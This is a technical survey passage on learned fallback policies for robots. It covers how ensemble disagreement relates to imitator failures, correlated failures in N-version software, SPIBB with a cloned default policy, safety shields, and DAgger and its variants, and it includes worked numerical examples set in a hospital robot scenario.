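There is better evidence that disagreement among imitators is informative. Disagreement-regularised imitation learning (DRIL) uses it as a training signal. Engineers clone five policies from resampled demonstrations, then let another imitator practise. It earns +1 for each step on which the five clones roughly agree and −1 for each step on which they don't, so it learns to stay in situations that the demonstrations cover. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (Petrazzini and Antonelo, 2026) tested the method on the Atari game Breakout. With one demonstration, an ordinary clone averaged 5 points and DRIL averaged 355, a gain that would be unlikely if disagreement were unrelated to the clone's mistakes.

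Their main experiment, a car-racing game, had mixed results. With one demonstration, DRIL beat the best clone by 61% or 112%, depending on which expert supplied the demonstration. With 20 demonstrations the difference was +6% or −7%, which fits the idea that disagreement is most useful when data are scarce. But these scores come from the best point in training, which the researchers identified using the game's real score. By the end of training, one policy had fallen from 802 points to 218. Each setting also had only one training run.

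The experiment compared two classes of learner. Gaussian learners can sample commands beyond the car's limits, which the software then clips, while Beta learners sample only valid commands. For the Beta learners, disagreement often stayed below the alarm threshold even when the car was scoring badly or had left the track. The Beta learners therefore received a reward of +1 on nearly every step and learned little from it.

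The low disagreement measured among the five clones off the track may be partly due to the formula, u = aᵀΣa, where a is the learner's action and Σ is the covariance of the clones' proposed actions. For steering alone, u is a² times the variance of the clones' steering commands. If that variance is 0.04, u is 0.04 when the learner steers as hard as it can (a = 1) and 0.0004 when it steers gently (a = 0.1). When the learner drives straight ahead (a = 0), u is zero for steering even if all five clones propose turning in different directions. Gaussian learners often chose extreme commands, which would make the same disagreement look larger.

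This matters for a fallback because two agents with identical ensembles can have very different alarms, depending on how engineers combine the predictions into a single number.

### How an ensemble can agree and be wrong

No choice of formula helps if the models really do agree on a wrong answer. Suppose each model's error has two parts, a shared error b that all the models make and an individual error that averages zero and has variance σ². Then:

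**Average squared error of one model = b² + σ²**

The spread among the models is an estimate of σ² only. It contains no information about b.

Suppose the hospital robot commands 1 metre per second on a wet floor, but its wheels slip so much that it moves at 0.4. Five world models trained in dry corridors predict speeds of 0.98, 0.99, 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02. The standard deviation of these predictions is about 0.016, while their error is about 0.6, nearly 40 times larger.

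The drift towards a constant that Kang and colleagues found could produce such shared errors, because ensemble members have similar training targets and so would drift towards similar constants. Five cloned drivers in a flood, for example, might agree almost perfectly on the average command. Disagreement might then rise in moderately unfamiliar states and fall again in very unfamiliar ones. This is an extrapolation, but it could explain why three surgical imitators raised the alarm for only 2 of the 20 unfamiliar starts.

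World models can share faults that come from their design. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* tested three trained copies of one model on a simulated running robot. Each had to predict how a change in the robot's actions would alter its speed five steps later. All three did worse than a model that predicted no effect, although the robot's current speed could be read from their internal states. The test scored each copy separately, so it does not show whether they made the same errors. If they were wrong in different directions, their disagreement would show up in an ensemble.

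The same paper tried to improve ensemble disagreement by combining it with a measure of closeness to the training data. On data not used to design the score, this ranked errors less accurately than disagreement alone, which remained informative. Changing the type of model may work better. Berger and colleagues, who found that image-based models drift back towards familiar states, also examined an ensemble that predicts a robot's joint positions and speeds directly. From unfamiliar starting points, its predictions were unstable and useless for planning, but the high disagreement between them was a warning that they were unreliable.

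If imitators agree on a wrong action, a monitor that relies on disagreement raises no alarm while the fallback makes a mistake. An experiment that looked only at failed fallbacks would catch these cases, but it would miss those where world models agree on a wrong prediction, because the planner then keeps control and the fallback is not used.

### The measurement that would settle it

The experiments so far use substitutes for one or both of the quantities in question. CARNOVEL and DRIL measure disagreement among imitators, while Ward et al. and Huang et al. measure the spread of a single world model. Nearly all of the experiments record whether a run failed rather than whether the imitator chose wrongly. These can differ, for example when a needle slips from the gripper even though the imitator did everything its demonstrator would have done.

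A direct test would record world-model disagreement and imitator error in the same states. These should include ordinary states, familiar places where the planner proposes something untried, positions a planner has put the robot in, and places where the world has changed. In each state, an ensemble of world models would estimate the value of the plan and the default to determine whether the unanimity rule would hand over control. Researchers would then ask the demonstrator what they would do and compare the answer with the imitator's choice.

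Disagreement between the models predicts the imitator's failures if the imitator errs more often when they disagree than when they agree. If it chose wrongly in 40 of 100 states with disagreement and in 5 of 100 without, the link would be strong. If it chose wrongly in 40 of 100 in both cases, disagreement would not predict its errors, however often the fallback crashed.

Huang and colleagues already have most of what this test requires: an imitator and a world model trained on the same demonstrations, and 400 recorded runs with the imitator in control. Researchers would still have to train the world model several more times, supply alternative plans for it to value, and ask the original operator to label a sample of the states. They could then repeat the test after also training the world models on a large set of recordings that the imitator never sees. If the two weaknesses are linked because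 of shared gaps in the data, the extra recordings should weaken the link.

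## Does a learned fallback fail exactly when it is invoked?

A fallback that failed exactly when invoked would fail in every state where it took control and cope in all the others. At the opposite extreme, its failures would have nothing to do with when it took control. To see where an agent lies between the two, pick a state at random from all those it meets. Let I be the event that the unanimity rule invokes the fallback there. Let F be the event that the imitator would fail if it had control, whether or not it gets it. The imitator's failure rate in the states where it takes over is then:

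**P(F|I) = P(F) + Cov(F, I) / P(I)**

P(F) is the imitator's average failure rate over all states, and P(I) is how often the rule invokes it. The covariance, P(F and I) − P(F) × P(I), measures how much more often failure and invocation coincide than they would if they were independent. The formula rearranges the definition of conditional probability, so it holds for any agent. The average failure rate equals the failure rate when the fallback is invoked if the covariance is zero, and understates it if the covariance is positive.

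Suppose 5% of the states the hospital robot encounters are unfamiliar. Suppose also that the imitator would fail, if invoked, in 1% of familiar states and 30% of unfamiliar ones, and that the rule invokes it in 10% of familiar states and 90% of unfamiliar ones. The table shows what happens in 100,000 states if failure and invocation are independent within each class.

| Class of state | States | Imitator would fail | Rule invokes it | Both |
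|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 95,000 | 950 | 9,500 | 95 |
| Unfamiliar | 5,000 | 1,500 | 4,500 | 1,350 |
| All | 100,000 | 2,450 | 14,000 | 1,445 |

The imitator would fail in about 2.5% of all states, but it fails in 10.3% of the states where it takes over (1,445 of 14,000). It still works in nearly nine out of ten of those states, so it is too strong to say that the fallback fails "exactly" when it is invoked. Another 1,005 of its potential failures do no harm, because they fall in states where the planner has control.

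With two classes of state, the covariance is the product of the two classes' shares, the gap in failure rates and the gap in invocation rates. Here it is 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.29 × 0.80, or about 0.011. If either gap were zero, the covariance would be zero too. For example, an imitator that copied a simple rule equally well everywhere would have no gap in failure rates, however often the world models disagreed in unfamiliar states.

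The independence assumption may not hold among unfamiliar states. Some are stranger than others, and the strangest may be the most likely both to make the imitator fail and to make the world models disagree. Without the assumption, P(F|I) could be anywhere from 7.1% to 17.5% with the same rates in each class.

Untried alternatives also trigger the rule in familiar states. If they raised the invocation rate there from 10% to 40%, P(F|I) would fall to 4.1%, but only because the robot would also use its fallback in thousands of easy states. The robot would not be safer, because the imitator would fail 1,730 times while in control instead of 1,445.

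Average test scores can therefore badly mislead engineers. If they test the imitator on held-out recordings, nearly all the states will be familiar and the failure rate will be about 1%, a tenth of the rate in use. The average is least informative about a fallback that the agent rarely needs. P(F|I) can be as high as P(F)/P(I), capped at 1, so if the rule invoked the imitator in only 2% of states, an average failure rate of 2.5% would be compatible with failure every time it was invoked. A better test would score the imitator only on states where the rule hands over control.

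### Programs that fail together

Software engineers faced a similar problem in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system acts on the majority's output. The system would be very reliable if the versions failed independently, and many engineers assumed that using separate teams would ensure this.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that they would not be. Let θ(x) be the proportion of all the programs people might write for a task that fail on input x. On any one input, two separately written programs fail independently, each with probability θ(x). But some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails, the input is probably a hard one and the other program is more likely to fail too. In the form given by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software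 design diversity*:

**P(second fails | first fails) = E[θ] + Var(θ) / E[θ]**

Here E[θ] is the average difficulty and Var(θ) its variance. This is the fallback formula with the first program's failure in place of I. The covariance has become a variance, which can't be negative, so the two programs fail independently only if every input is equally hard. In a small example that Littlewood and colleagues invented, a randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of inputs, but once one program has failed, a second fails on the same input about 64% of the time.

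Knight and Leveson confirmed this effect in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities write a missile-interception program from the same specification, then ran every version on a million random tests. Twenty-three of the versions succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests, but two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 127 tests, according to the calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Students working separately sometimes made the same subtle mistake. For example, four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision the task required.

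Programs written by AI agents also tend to fail on the same inputs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 such programs and found 429 joint failures, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

The comparison with a learned fallback is loose, because an imitator and a world model are not two attempts at the same program. They may both have difficulty with states missing from their common logs, but different states can also be hard for each. In that case, a covariance between the two difficulty functions replaces the variance, and it can be small or even negative. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* generalised Eckhardt and Lee's model to cover this case and found that using different development methods makes joint failures less likely. This supports training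 the robot's world models on recordings that are not used to train the imitator, or using a fallback that is not derived from the logs.

A backup can be worth having even if it shares many of the main system's weaknesses. Ron and colleagues combined programs with correlated failures in threes and took a majority vote, and the average number of failures per million tests fell from 387 to 131.

### Would the planner have done better?

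Whether a 10.3% failure rate is acceptable depends on how often the planner would have failed in the same 14,000 states. For example, a fallback that fails 30% of the time in unfamiliar states is worth having if the planner would fail 60% of the time in those states.

Suppose the planner would also fail in 3% of the familiar states where the rule overrules it, mostly by taking actions the driver never took. The table compares the fallback with this planner and with a better one that fails in 10% of the unfamiliar states.

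| Who has control in the 14,000 states | Failures in familiar states | Failures in unfamiliar states | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | 95 | 1,350 | 10.3% |
| Planner that fails 60% of the time when unfamiliar | 285 | 2,700 | 21.3% |
| Planner that fails 10% of the time when unfamiliar | 285 | 450 | 5.3% |

The same fallback halves the number of failures in one case and roughly doubles it in the other. With either planner, it is the better choice in familiar states, so an agent that could tell familiar states from novel ones might do best by falling back only in the familiar ones, contrary to the usual intuition about when caution requires a fallback.

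A count of failures also doesn't show how severe each one is. In the flooded corridor, a mistake by the planner would cause an unnecessary detour, while one by the imitator could ruin the battery. Engineers should therefore compare expected losses where they can estimate them.

The unanimity rule makes a related comparison, but it relies only on the world models' predictions, so its quality depends on how they model the default. If each model calculates the default's value by assuming that the human driver will take over, when in fact a clone will, it will overrate the default. Plans will then have to outperform a better driver than the one the robot has, and the rule will invoke the clone too often. To avoid this, the models would have to predict what the clone would do, including its mistakes in unfamiliar states.

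The planner's failure rate in these states is hard to measure because only one policy can act at a time. In a simulator, researchers can run each policy from the same state. On a real robot, they could randomly choose which policy gets control at each handover, at least where a failure would do little harm.

### A test with a cloned default

The closest direct test is by Simão and colleagues, who gave the SPIBB algorithm a default policy learned by imitation from the same data it used to evaluate its plans. The default and the evaluation therefore shared blind spots, which is the concern with a learned fallback.

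SPIBB applies its count threshold separately to each action. Suppose the logs contain 50 examples of the driver at a junction. The driver goes straight in 30 of them, slows down in 15, turns left in 4 and reverses in 1. If the threshold is 10 examples, turning left and reversing fall below it, so SPIBB keeps the default's probabilities for them, 8% and 2%. It gives the remaining 90% to whichever of the other two actions has the higher estimated value.

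The agent therefore keeps reversing 2% of the time, even if it estimates that reversing will turn out very badly. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* includes a variant that is allowed to take rare actions less often than the default does, but not more often. This variant loses the formal guarantee, but it was safer than the original algorithm in the paper's experiments.

In a state with no visits, every action is below the threshold, so SPIBB leaves the whole choice to the default policy. If that policy was cloned by counting, it has no data for the state either and acts at random. The average loss in performance can still be small, because states that never appeared in the logs are usually rare in the environment that produced the logs.

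The theorem in the paper makes this precise. Suppose SPIBB with the true default would fall short of the demonstrator by at most ζ, with high probability. With a cloned default, the bound becomes:

**Shortfall ≤ ζ + [2R / (1 − γ)] × √[(3|S||A| + 4 ln(1/δ′)) / 2N]**

R is the largest reward available in one step, and γ is the discount factor, so a reward one step later counts γ times as much. |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and N is the number of recorded runs. The clone adds 2δ′ to the permitted chance that the guarantee fails.

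The second term comes from not knowing the true default, and Simão and colleagues use an example to explain why extra caution can't reduce it. If caution alone could remove it, an engineer could take an empty dataset, pretend that an optimal policy had produced it, and expect an agent at least as good as that policy. Longer runs don't help either, because steps within a run depend on each other and a few long runs may all go the same way.

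The bound is very loose. For a small world with 50 states and 4 actions and a δ′ of 5%, the term is 39% of the largest possible difference between two policies after 2,000 runs, and reducing it to 10% would take about 30,600 runs. The ζ term is even looser. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a 5% permitted chance of failure, the threshold must be about 56 million examples per action to bring the part of ζ that comes from sampling error below a tenth of the largest possible return. Simão and colleagues used a threshold of 7 in their experiments on worlds of this size. The evidence that the method works in practice therefore comes from the experiments, not from the guarantee.

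In the helicopter tests, each policy had to fly from the bottom-left corner of an area towards the top-right, using nine thrust commands. Flying too fast ended the attempt with a score of −1. Leaving the area ended it with a score between −1 and 10, higher the closer the helicopter was to the top-right corner. The researchers generated 1,000 datasets for each algorithm and trained a policy on each. The table gives the results with 3,000 recorded steps per dataset.

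| Policy | Average score | Score exceeded by 99% of policies | Share of policies above 2.27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy (true default) | 2.27 | 2.18 | 49.9% |
| Neural clone of it | 1.47 | 0.75 | 0.2% |
| SPIBB with the true default | 2.85 | 1.90 | 92.8% |
| SPIBB with the clone | 2.29 | 1.43 | 58.2% |
| Penalty for rare actions, no default | 0.37 | −0.99 | 0.6% |
| Ordinary deep reinforcement learning | −0.77 | −1.00 | 0.1% |

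With a clone in place of the true default, SPIBB scored 0.56 points lower on average and lost nearly all of its gain over the original policy. Anyone who checked only that the agent improved on its default would miss this loss. But SPIBB with the clone still did far better than ordinary deep reinforcement learning, which optimises freely on the same data and averaged −0.77, so deferring to the clone in sparsely recorded states was clearly right even though the clone was mediocre. The combination also did better than the clone alone.

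With more data (10,000 steps), however, the algorithm that penalised rare actions and had no default averaged 3.16, slightly more than SPIBB with the clone at 2.97. But it was much less reliable. Its worst 1% of policies scored below 0.23, compared with 2.15 for SPIBB.

A second clone shows that a fallback's own average score can be a poor guide to its usefulness. This clone estimated the default by counting recorded states close to the current one, and with 3,000 steps it averaged only 1.22, below the neural clone's 1.47. Simão and colleagues also tested Soft-SPIBB, which has no fixed threshold but gives the agent a budget for departing from its default. Departures use up more of it where there is less data. With this algorithm, the agent averaged 2.66 when the weaker clone was its default and 2.48 when the neural clone was. Perhaps many of the weaker clone's errors were in states where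 the agent could depart from it, but the paper does not report the results by state that would be needed to confirm this.

In small random worlds, SPIBB did slightly better on average with an estimated default than with the true one. Simão and colleagues suggest that the estimation errors help more than they hurt, because the agent benefits when the clone overuses a good action and can plan a route around states where it overuses a bad one. With small datasets, however, the worst 1% of SPIBB policies did about as badly as the worst clones. An agent with very little data mostly reproduces its fallback, so it has few chances to steer around the fallback's mistakes.

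These experiments score whole runs, so they do not measure P(F|I). But they support the claim that a cloned default can be worth having even though it shares the agent's blind spots, at least while the environment stays the same.

### When the world changes

The theorem compares the agent, the clone and the demonstrator only in the environment that produced the data. If that environment changes, neither term of the bound is still justified.

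The first term depends on the true world being in the plausible set. Suppose the main corridor floods and the robot's state records its position but not the condition of the floor. The logs still contain 400 visits to that position, so every common action passes the threshold and SPIBB optimises for a dry corridor. The agent doesn't use the fallback because the flood doesn't change its recorded state. If the state does include the water, the count is zero and the clone takes over without any relevant examples.

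The second term depends on the clone reaching roughly the same states as the demonstrator. With many runs, the term is small because the clone is accurate in common states and rarely enters the others. After a flood, the robot may meet one of those rare states every day, so its rarity no longer limits the effect of the clone's errors there.

A change can also alter how the person drives. Someone who sees water will probably drive differently than they did in the recordings, so even a perfect copy of the recorded behaviour might no longer be as good as the person. Eckhardt and Lee's analysis of redundant software relies on a similar assumption, that inputs keep coming from the same distribution.

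A change in the world alters the mix of states in the formula for P(F|I). If the share of unfamiliar states in the hospital rose from 5% to 30%, with every other rate the same, the average failure rate would rise from 2.5% to 9.7%, and the fallback's failure rate while in control would rise from 10.3% to 24.0%. A test before the flood would not predict either of these higher rates.

### Reducing handovers and correcting the default

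Some recent work keeps the fallback rule but uses a default that is known exactly, which removes the cloning error. The method in *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) lets a learner abstain on cases it can't judge and uses the existing policy for those cases. It adopts the result only if a lower confidence bound shows an improvement. In more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, it returned a policy worse than the existing one at most 5% of the time.

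*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) applies similar logic to language models. A model can often improve its answers by generating N candidates and keeping the one a reward model scores highest. The method uses an N above 1 only if the lower confidence bound on the improvement is positive, and otherwise falls back to a single answer. This decision applies to the whole policy, so one unfamiliar question would not trigger the fallback.

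One remedy for an agent that has to use a clone is to invoke it less often in unfamiliar states. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, do this by pooling data from states where engineers know that an action's outcomes follow the same probabilities. If the robot's wheels slip equally often in the corridor, on the ramp and at the loading dock, the agent can estimate slipping at the dock from all 429 visits instead of only the 4 to the dock. It can then judge actions there that it would otherwise have left to the default. A further technique, which requires no data, discards an action if its best possible outcome is worse than what another action guarantees. Across five benchmarks, these methods reduced the data needed by multiple orders of magnitude, although they assume that the default is known.

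Suppose pooling cut the robot's invocation rate in unfamiliar states from 90% to 30%. P(F|I) would fall from 10.3% to 5.0%, and the fallback would fail 545 times per 100,000 states instead of 1,445. But the planner would handle 3,000 more unfamiliar states, so this would be an improvement only if the pooled data applied to them. Pooling data from wet and dry floors, for example, would make the agent overconfident on a flooded floor.

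Galesloot and colleagues correct the default itself and, like Simão and colleagues, test this on defaults estimated from data. They use the logs to calculate a range for the probability of each outcome, then work out each action's worst-case chance of violating a safety requirement, such as reaching a goal without entering a dangerous state first. A "shield" forbids actions for which this chance is too high and divides their probability equally among the permitted ones. At the junction, the clone went straight with probability 60%, slowed down with 30%, turned left with 8% and reversed with 2%. A shield that forbade turning left and reversing would raise the probability of going straight to 65% and of slowing down to 35%.

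The shield helped most with small datasets, where the agent depends most on its default. Galesloot and colleagues trained each algorithm on 1,000 datasets in a simplified version of Pac-Man. At every dataset size, the worst 10 shielded policies did better on average than the unshielded policies overall. On a slippery grid with holes, shielded agents with little data usually failed to reach the goal but stayed out of the holes. Unshielded agents failed to reach the goal and also took unsafe actions.

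The shield can do this because it has information that the logs lack. Galesloot and colleagues assume that engineers have listed the dangerous states and know which states each action could lead to, even if they do not know the probabilities. In an unvisited state, the ranges are so wide that the shield relies almost entirely on this knowledge. It would keep the robot out of the water only if someone had anticipated floods and marked the flooded corridor as dangerous.

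## How does DAgger work, and how much of the problem does it remove?

Behaviour cloning leaves an imitator without examples of the states that its own mistakes lead to. An obvious remedy is to let the imitator drive, see where it ends up, and have the demonstrator say what to do there. Ross and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The demonstrator performs the task, and engineers train a first imitator on the recordings.
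2. The demonstrator and the imitator then perform the task together. At each step, the demonstrator chooses the action with probability β, and otherwise the imitator does.
3. The demonstrator labels every state reached with the action they would take there, whoever was in control.
4. Engineers add these labels to all the earlier data and train a new imitator on everything.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 with a smaller β each time, and keep the imitator that does best in validation.

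If the hospital robot drifts towards a wall in step 2, the driver labels those states "steer away", and the next imitator has examples of getting back to the middle. In the simplest version, β is 1 in the first round and 0 afterwards, so the demonstrator is in control only in the first round. Keeping the demonstrator partly in control for longer can help, because early imitators make mistakes that later ones won't, and labels for the states those mistakes lead to soon become irrelevant.

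### The no-regret guarantee

Each new imitator reaches different states, so the learner faces a different problem in every round. Ross and colleagues handle this with the theory of online learning. Write ℓᵢ(π) for the average loss of a policy π on the states visited in round i, and πᵢ for the policy that acted in that round. A learning method has "no regret" if, over N rounds,

**(1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(πᵢ) ≤ ε_N + γ_N**

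where γ_N shrinks to zero as N grows. Here ε_N is the average loss of the best single policy that anyone could have picked in hindsight. Retraining on all the data so far has this property if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount.

Once β is 0, ℓᵢ(πᵢ) is the imitator's loss in the states it reached itself. At least one value in a list is no higher than the average, so at least one imitator in the sequence has a loss of at most ε_N + γ_N in its own states. Behaviour cloning gives no such bound on this loss. The linear bound on extra cost depends on the same loss, so after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, DAgger's extra cost is at most uTε_N plus a constant.

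The theorem assumes that the loss is bounded and never less than the chance of choosing a different action from the demonstrator. It also assumes that β shrinks fast enough and that engineers record unlimited runs in each round. With only a few runs per round, DAgger needs on the order of u²T² rounds. For a task of 100 steps in which a mistake adds at most 5 to the total cost, that is 250,000 rounds before any constants. A neural network's loss isn't convex in its weights, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover most modern imitators.

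The bound is also useful only if ε_N is small. If the driver reacts to a sound that the robot can't hear, no policy available to the robot can match the driver's choices, and ε_N stays high no matter how many rounds the engineers run.

### Two video games

The original experiments used very simple imitators. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game with a track that floats in space, a linear model chose a steering angle five times a second from a 25 × 19-pixel image. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labels from a human player. An imitator trained only on the human's own laps did not improve with more of them, because most were nearly identical and had no examples of recovering from a mistake. DAgger's imitator almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds, and never did after 15. The imitator trained with SMILe, an older method that randomly mixes the imitators from all its rounds, still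 fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that could simulate the game exactly. It always jumped over obstacles from some distance away, so a clone that walked right up to one often got stuck. DAgger's early imitators got stuck too, but the planner then labelled those states and later imitators learned to get out of them. The best version travelled an average of 3,030 units per stage, out of roughly 4,250, with β, the planner's share of the actions, halving each round. Setting β to 0 after the first round gave slightly less, 2,980, perhaps because the early data contained many images of Mario stuck in the same place. When β fell by only 10% per round, it was still about 14% in the twentieth and last round, and the imitator was still improving.

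### Labels for a fallback

In both games, the imitator eventually controlled the whole run. A fallback controls only the parts that the planner leaves to it, so ordinary DAgger would collect labels for the wrong states. If the hospital let the imitator drive alone from the pharmacy, the driver might label many states near walls but none halfway past a parked trolley, where only the planner would have taken the robot. The engineers should therefore run the complete agent, with its planner, world models and unanimity rule, and have the driver label the states in which the fallback has control.

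This makes useful labels scarce. If the fallback has control in 2% of steps, 10,000 steps give 200 useful labels. At one step per second, those 10,000 steps take nearly three hours of driving, and collecting 10,000 useful labels would take about 139 hours. The driver can skip labeling the other 98% of states, but the robot still has to pass through them. The 200 labels are also not independent, because if the fallback keeps control for ten steps at a time, they come from only 20 handovers.

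The no-regret argument should still apply to the complete agent, because it holds however the states change from round to round. However, a low average loss over the whole run is weak evidence that the fallback performs well in the 2% of steps it controls.

Retraining also changes the default, which changes when the unanimity rule lets the planner take control. In the flooded corridor, turning back was worth 5 points under every world model, while driving on was worth 8, −20 and −50. If the driver's labels teach the imitator to stop at the water, and stopping is worth 2 points under every model, then turning back beats the new default under all three. The planner therefore takes control, and the robot no longer needs its fallback there.

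A better default can also take control away from the planner. At the parked trolley, overtaking scored 7 points under model C and waiting scored 4. If retraining raised the default's score under C to 7, the planner would no longer be allowed to overtake, and the next round would need labels at the trolley. The world models may also change if they learn from the new recordings. An imitator that did well in round 5 was working with that round's planner and world models, so engineers should test and deploy them all together.

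### Choosing states to label

Engineers could seek out disagreement by searching a simulator for states where the unanimity rule would reject the plan, then putting the robot in some of them and asking the driver what to do. If the fallback had control in half of the steps collected this way, 10,000 steps would give 5,000 useful labels.

But many of those labels might do little to improve the imitator, because world models' predictions can differ for an untried action even in a corridor where the imitator already has 400 examples. In the earlier example, only about a third of the 14,000 handovers were in unfamiliar states. At that rate, about 64 of the original 200 labels would come from places where the imitator had little data.

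Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues analyse a way to avoid such waste in *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*. Their algorithm uses every model of the demonstrator that fits the labels so far, and requests a new label only if those models leave the demonstrator's best action in doubt. This test resembles the unanimity rule, but its models describe the driver instead of the world. AdaRIP, a driving method that hands control to an expert when its imitators disagree, has a similar trigger. A hospital could combine the two tests, requesting labels where the world models reject the plan and the models of the driver also disagree.

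Deliberately chosen states won't appear in the same proportions as in ordinary use, so DAgger's guarantee doesn't directly apply. Engineers would still need some labels from ordinary runs to estimate how often the fallback makes mistakes.

### Who decides when the human acts?

DAgger is awkward for human demonstrators. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that people drive badly without feedback from their own steering. While the imitator is driving, the demonstrator's commands have no effect on the car, so the labels get worse. Labelling every state is also exhausting. Later variants of DAgger differ mainly in how they decide when the human takes over.

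| Method | Who or what decides | When the demonstrator acts |
|---|---|---|
| DAgger | A random draw | With probability β at each step |
| SafeDAgger | A learned safety policy | When it predicts that the imitator's action would be too far from the demonstrator's |
| EnsembleDAgger | A fixed rule | When the imitator's action is too far from the demonstrator's, or an ensemble of imitators varies too much |
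| HG-DAgger | The human | When the situation looks unsafe |
| ThriftyDAgger | The robot, within a budget for human help | When the state is novel or risky |

Zhang and Cho's SafeDAgger adds a safety policy, a second network that predicts, without consulting the demonstrator, whether the imitator's steering would differ from the demonstrator's by more than a set amount. The demonstrator drives in the states this network flags, and only those states get labels. In a racing simulator, with a program as the demonstrator, SafeDAgger needed far fewer labels than DAgger and completed more laps without crashing. Zhang and Cho argue that judging safety is easier than driving, since it may be enough to tell a crowded road from an empty one. But the safety policy could also be wrong about situations missing from its training data, such as a flood.

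*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) lets the imitator act only if its action is close to the demonstrator's and the variance across an ensemble's predictions is low. A limit on the difference alone doesn't suit every state, because a steering error that is harmless in an open space may be serious beside a wall. Ideally the limit would tighten near danger, but the learner doesn't know where the dangers are. The variance rule uses unfamiliarity as a substitute for danger. Experts keep away from danger, so states unlike those in the demonstrations are more likely to be close to it. In tests on a simulated running robot, the paper reported that the variance rule alone trained a better imitator than the difference rule alone at the same level of safety. Only the variance rule could work without the demonstrator present, since the difference rule needs the demonstrator's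 action for comparison.

EnsembleDAgger takes control away from the imitator in unfamiliar states, but the unanimity rule tends to give it control there. If unfamiliar states are more dangerous on average, a learned fallback takes over where its mistakes are likely to do the most harm.

HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger) avoids constant switching by letting the person decide when to take over and when to give control back. The labels are better, but they may come from less useful states. Wang and Kantor (2026) note in *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* that a long period of human driving can take the robot far from any state the imitator would have reached.

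### DAgger in 2026

Language-model agents are a convenient test of DAgger because a stronger model can label every step, which would be tiring for a human demonstrator. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained small "student" models to fix software bugs by copying a 30-billion-parameter "teacher". A state was the whole history of the session, and an action was one turn, such as searching a file or editing code. Either the student or the teacher, chosen at random, took each turn, with the teacher's share shrinking over time. The teacher labelled every turn.

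The table gives the share of 466 real software problems from SWE-bench Verified that each student solved. The students have 4 billion and 8 billion parameters.

| Training method | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Copying the teacher's successful runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| Student acts alone, teacher scores its words | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts each run, teacher finishes it | 24.5% | 27.3% |
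| DAgger, mixed turn by turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Li and colleagues also measured how far the 4B student's choices diverged from the teacher's in states the student had reached itself. When the student copied only the teacher's runs, the KL divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With DAgger it stayed near 0.10. This is fairly direct evidence that DAgger reduced covariate shift, but the 4B DAgger student was still not good at programming. Of the patches it submitted that failed, 64% were wrong solutions.

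How much DAgger helps depends heavily on the demonstrator. Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty*, trained networks to assign patients to four physicians as the patients called a clinic. They compared DAgger with ordinary cloning over the same number of simulated runs, 4,000. When the demonstrator was a program that was given the later calls in advance, DAgger cut the average cost by about 8%, from 2,137 to 1,957. When the demonstrator planned for a single possible future, the reduction was 0.9%, and when it planned for 5 to 30 possible futures, the reduction was at most 0.5%.

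Gawas and colleagues explain that the program with perfect foresight visited a narrow set of states, so its imitator often left them. Imitators of the other programs rarely reached unfamiliar states. Choosing a better demonstrator also helped more than DAgger did. A network that cloned the planner with 30 possible futures had a cost of 1,679 without any interaction, below the 1,957 that DAgger achieved with the perfect-foresight program.

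A fallback often starts in an unfamiliar state, so it might benefit more from DAgger than these imitators did on average, but only if the demonstrator has time to act there. Wang and Kantor tested HG-DAgger on two simulated robot arms, with a planning program standing in for the human. On a flat arm reaching around obstacles, success rose from 68.0% for a clone to 79.9% after one round of HG-DAgger and 87.3% after five. On an arm reaching for a lever in a cluttered engine room, success was 58.0% for the clone, 57.4% after one round and 58.1% after two. Most failures were collisions in the first second, which limited what the interventions could cover. A fallback that goes wrong immediately after a handover could be equally hard to correct.

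*Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues, 2026) uses a demonstrator only for the initial training. Each network in the ensemble sees a different random subset of the robot's sensor readings, so if one sensor fails, only some networks receive the bad reading. The ensemble combines the networks' proposed actions, giving more weight to the more confident networks, and after every step it trains each network towards the combined action.

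They pretrained these ensembles on 50 expert runs of a simulated four-legged robot, then added a constant error to the reading for one leg joint. The robot could no longer walk. When each network received about 50% or 70% of the readings, retraining brought performance close to its original level within 100 episodes. An ensemble whose networks received every reading did not recover. After a different sensor failed completely, the best ensembles recovered only partly.

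The method works because some of the networks still choose the right action. In a flood, none of them may have learned the right action, and training them towards their combined answer would make them more consistent but no more correct. A hospital robot might therefore recover from a knock to a wheel sensor but still drive into floodwater.

### Situations that DAgger misses

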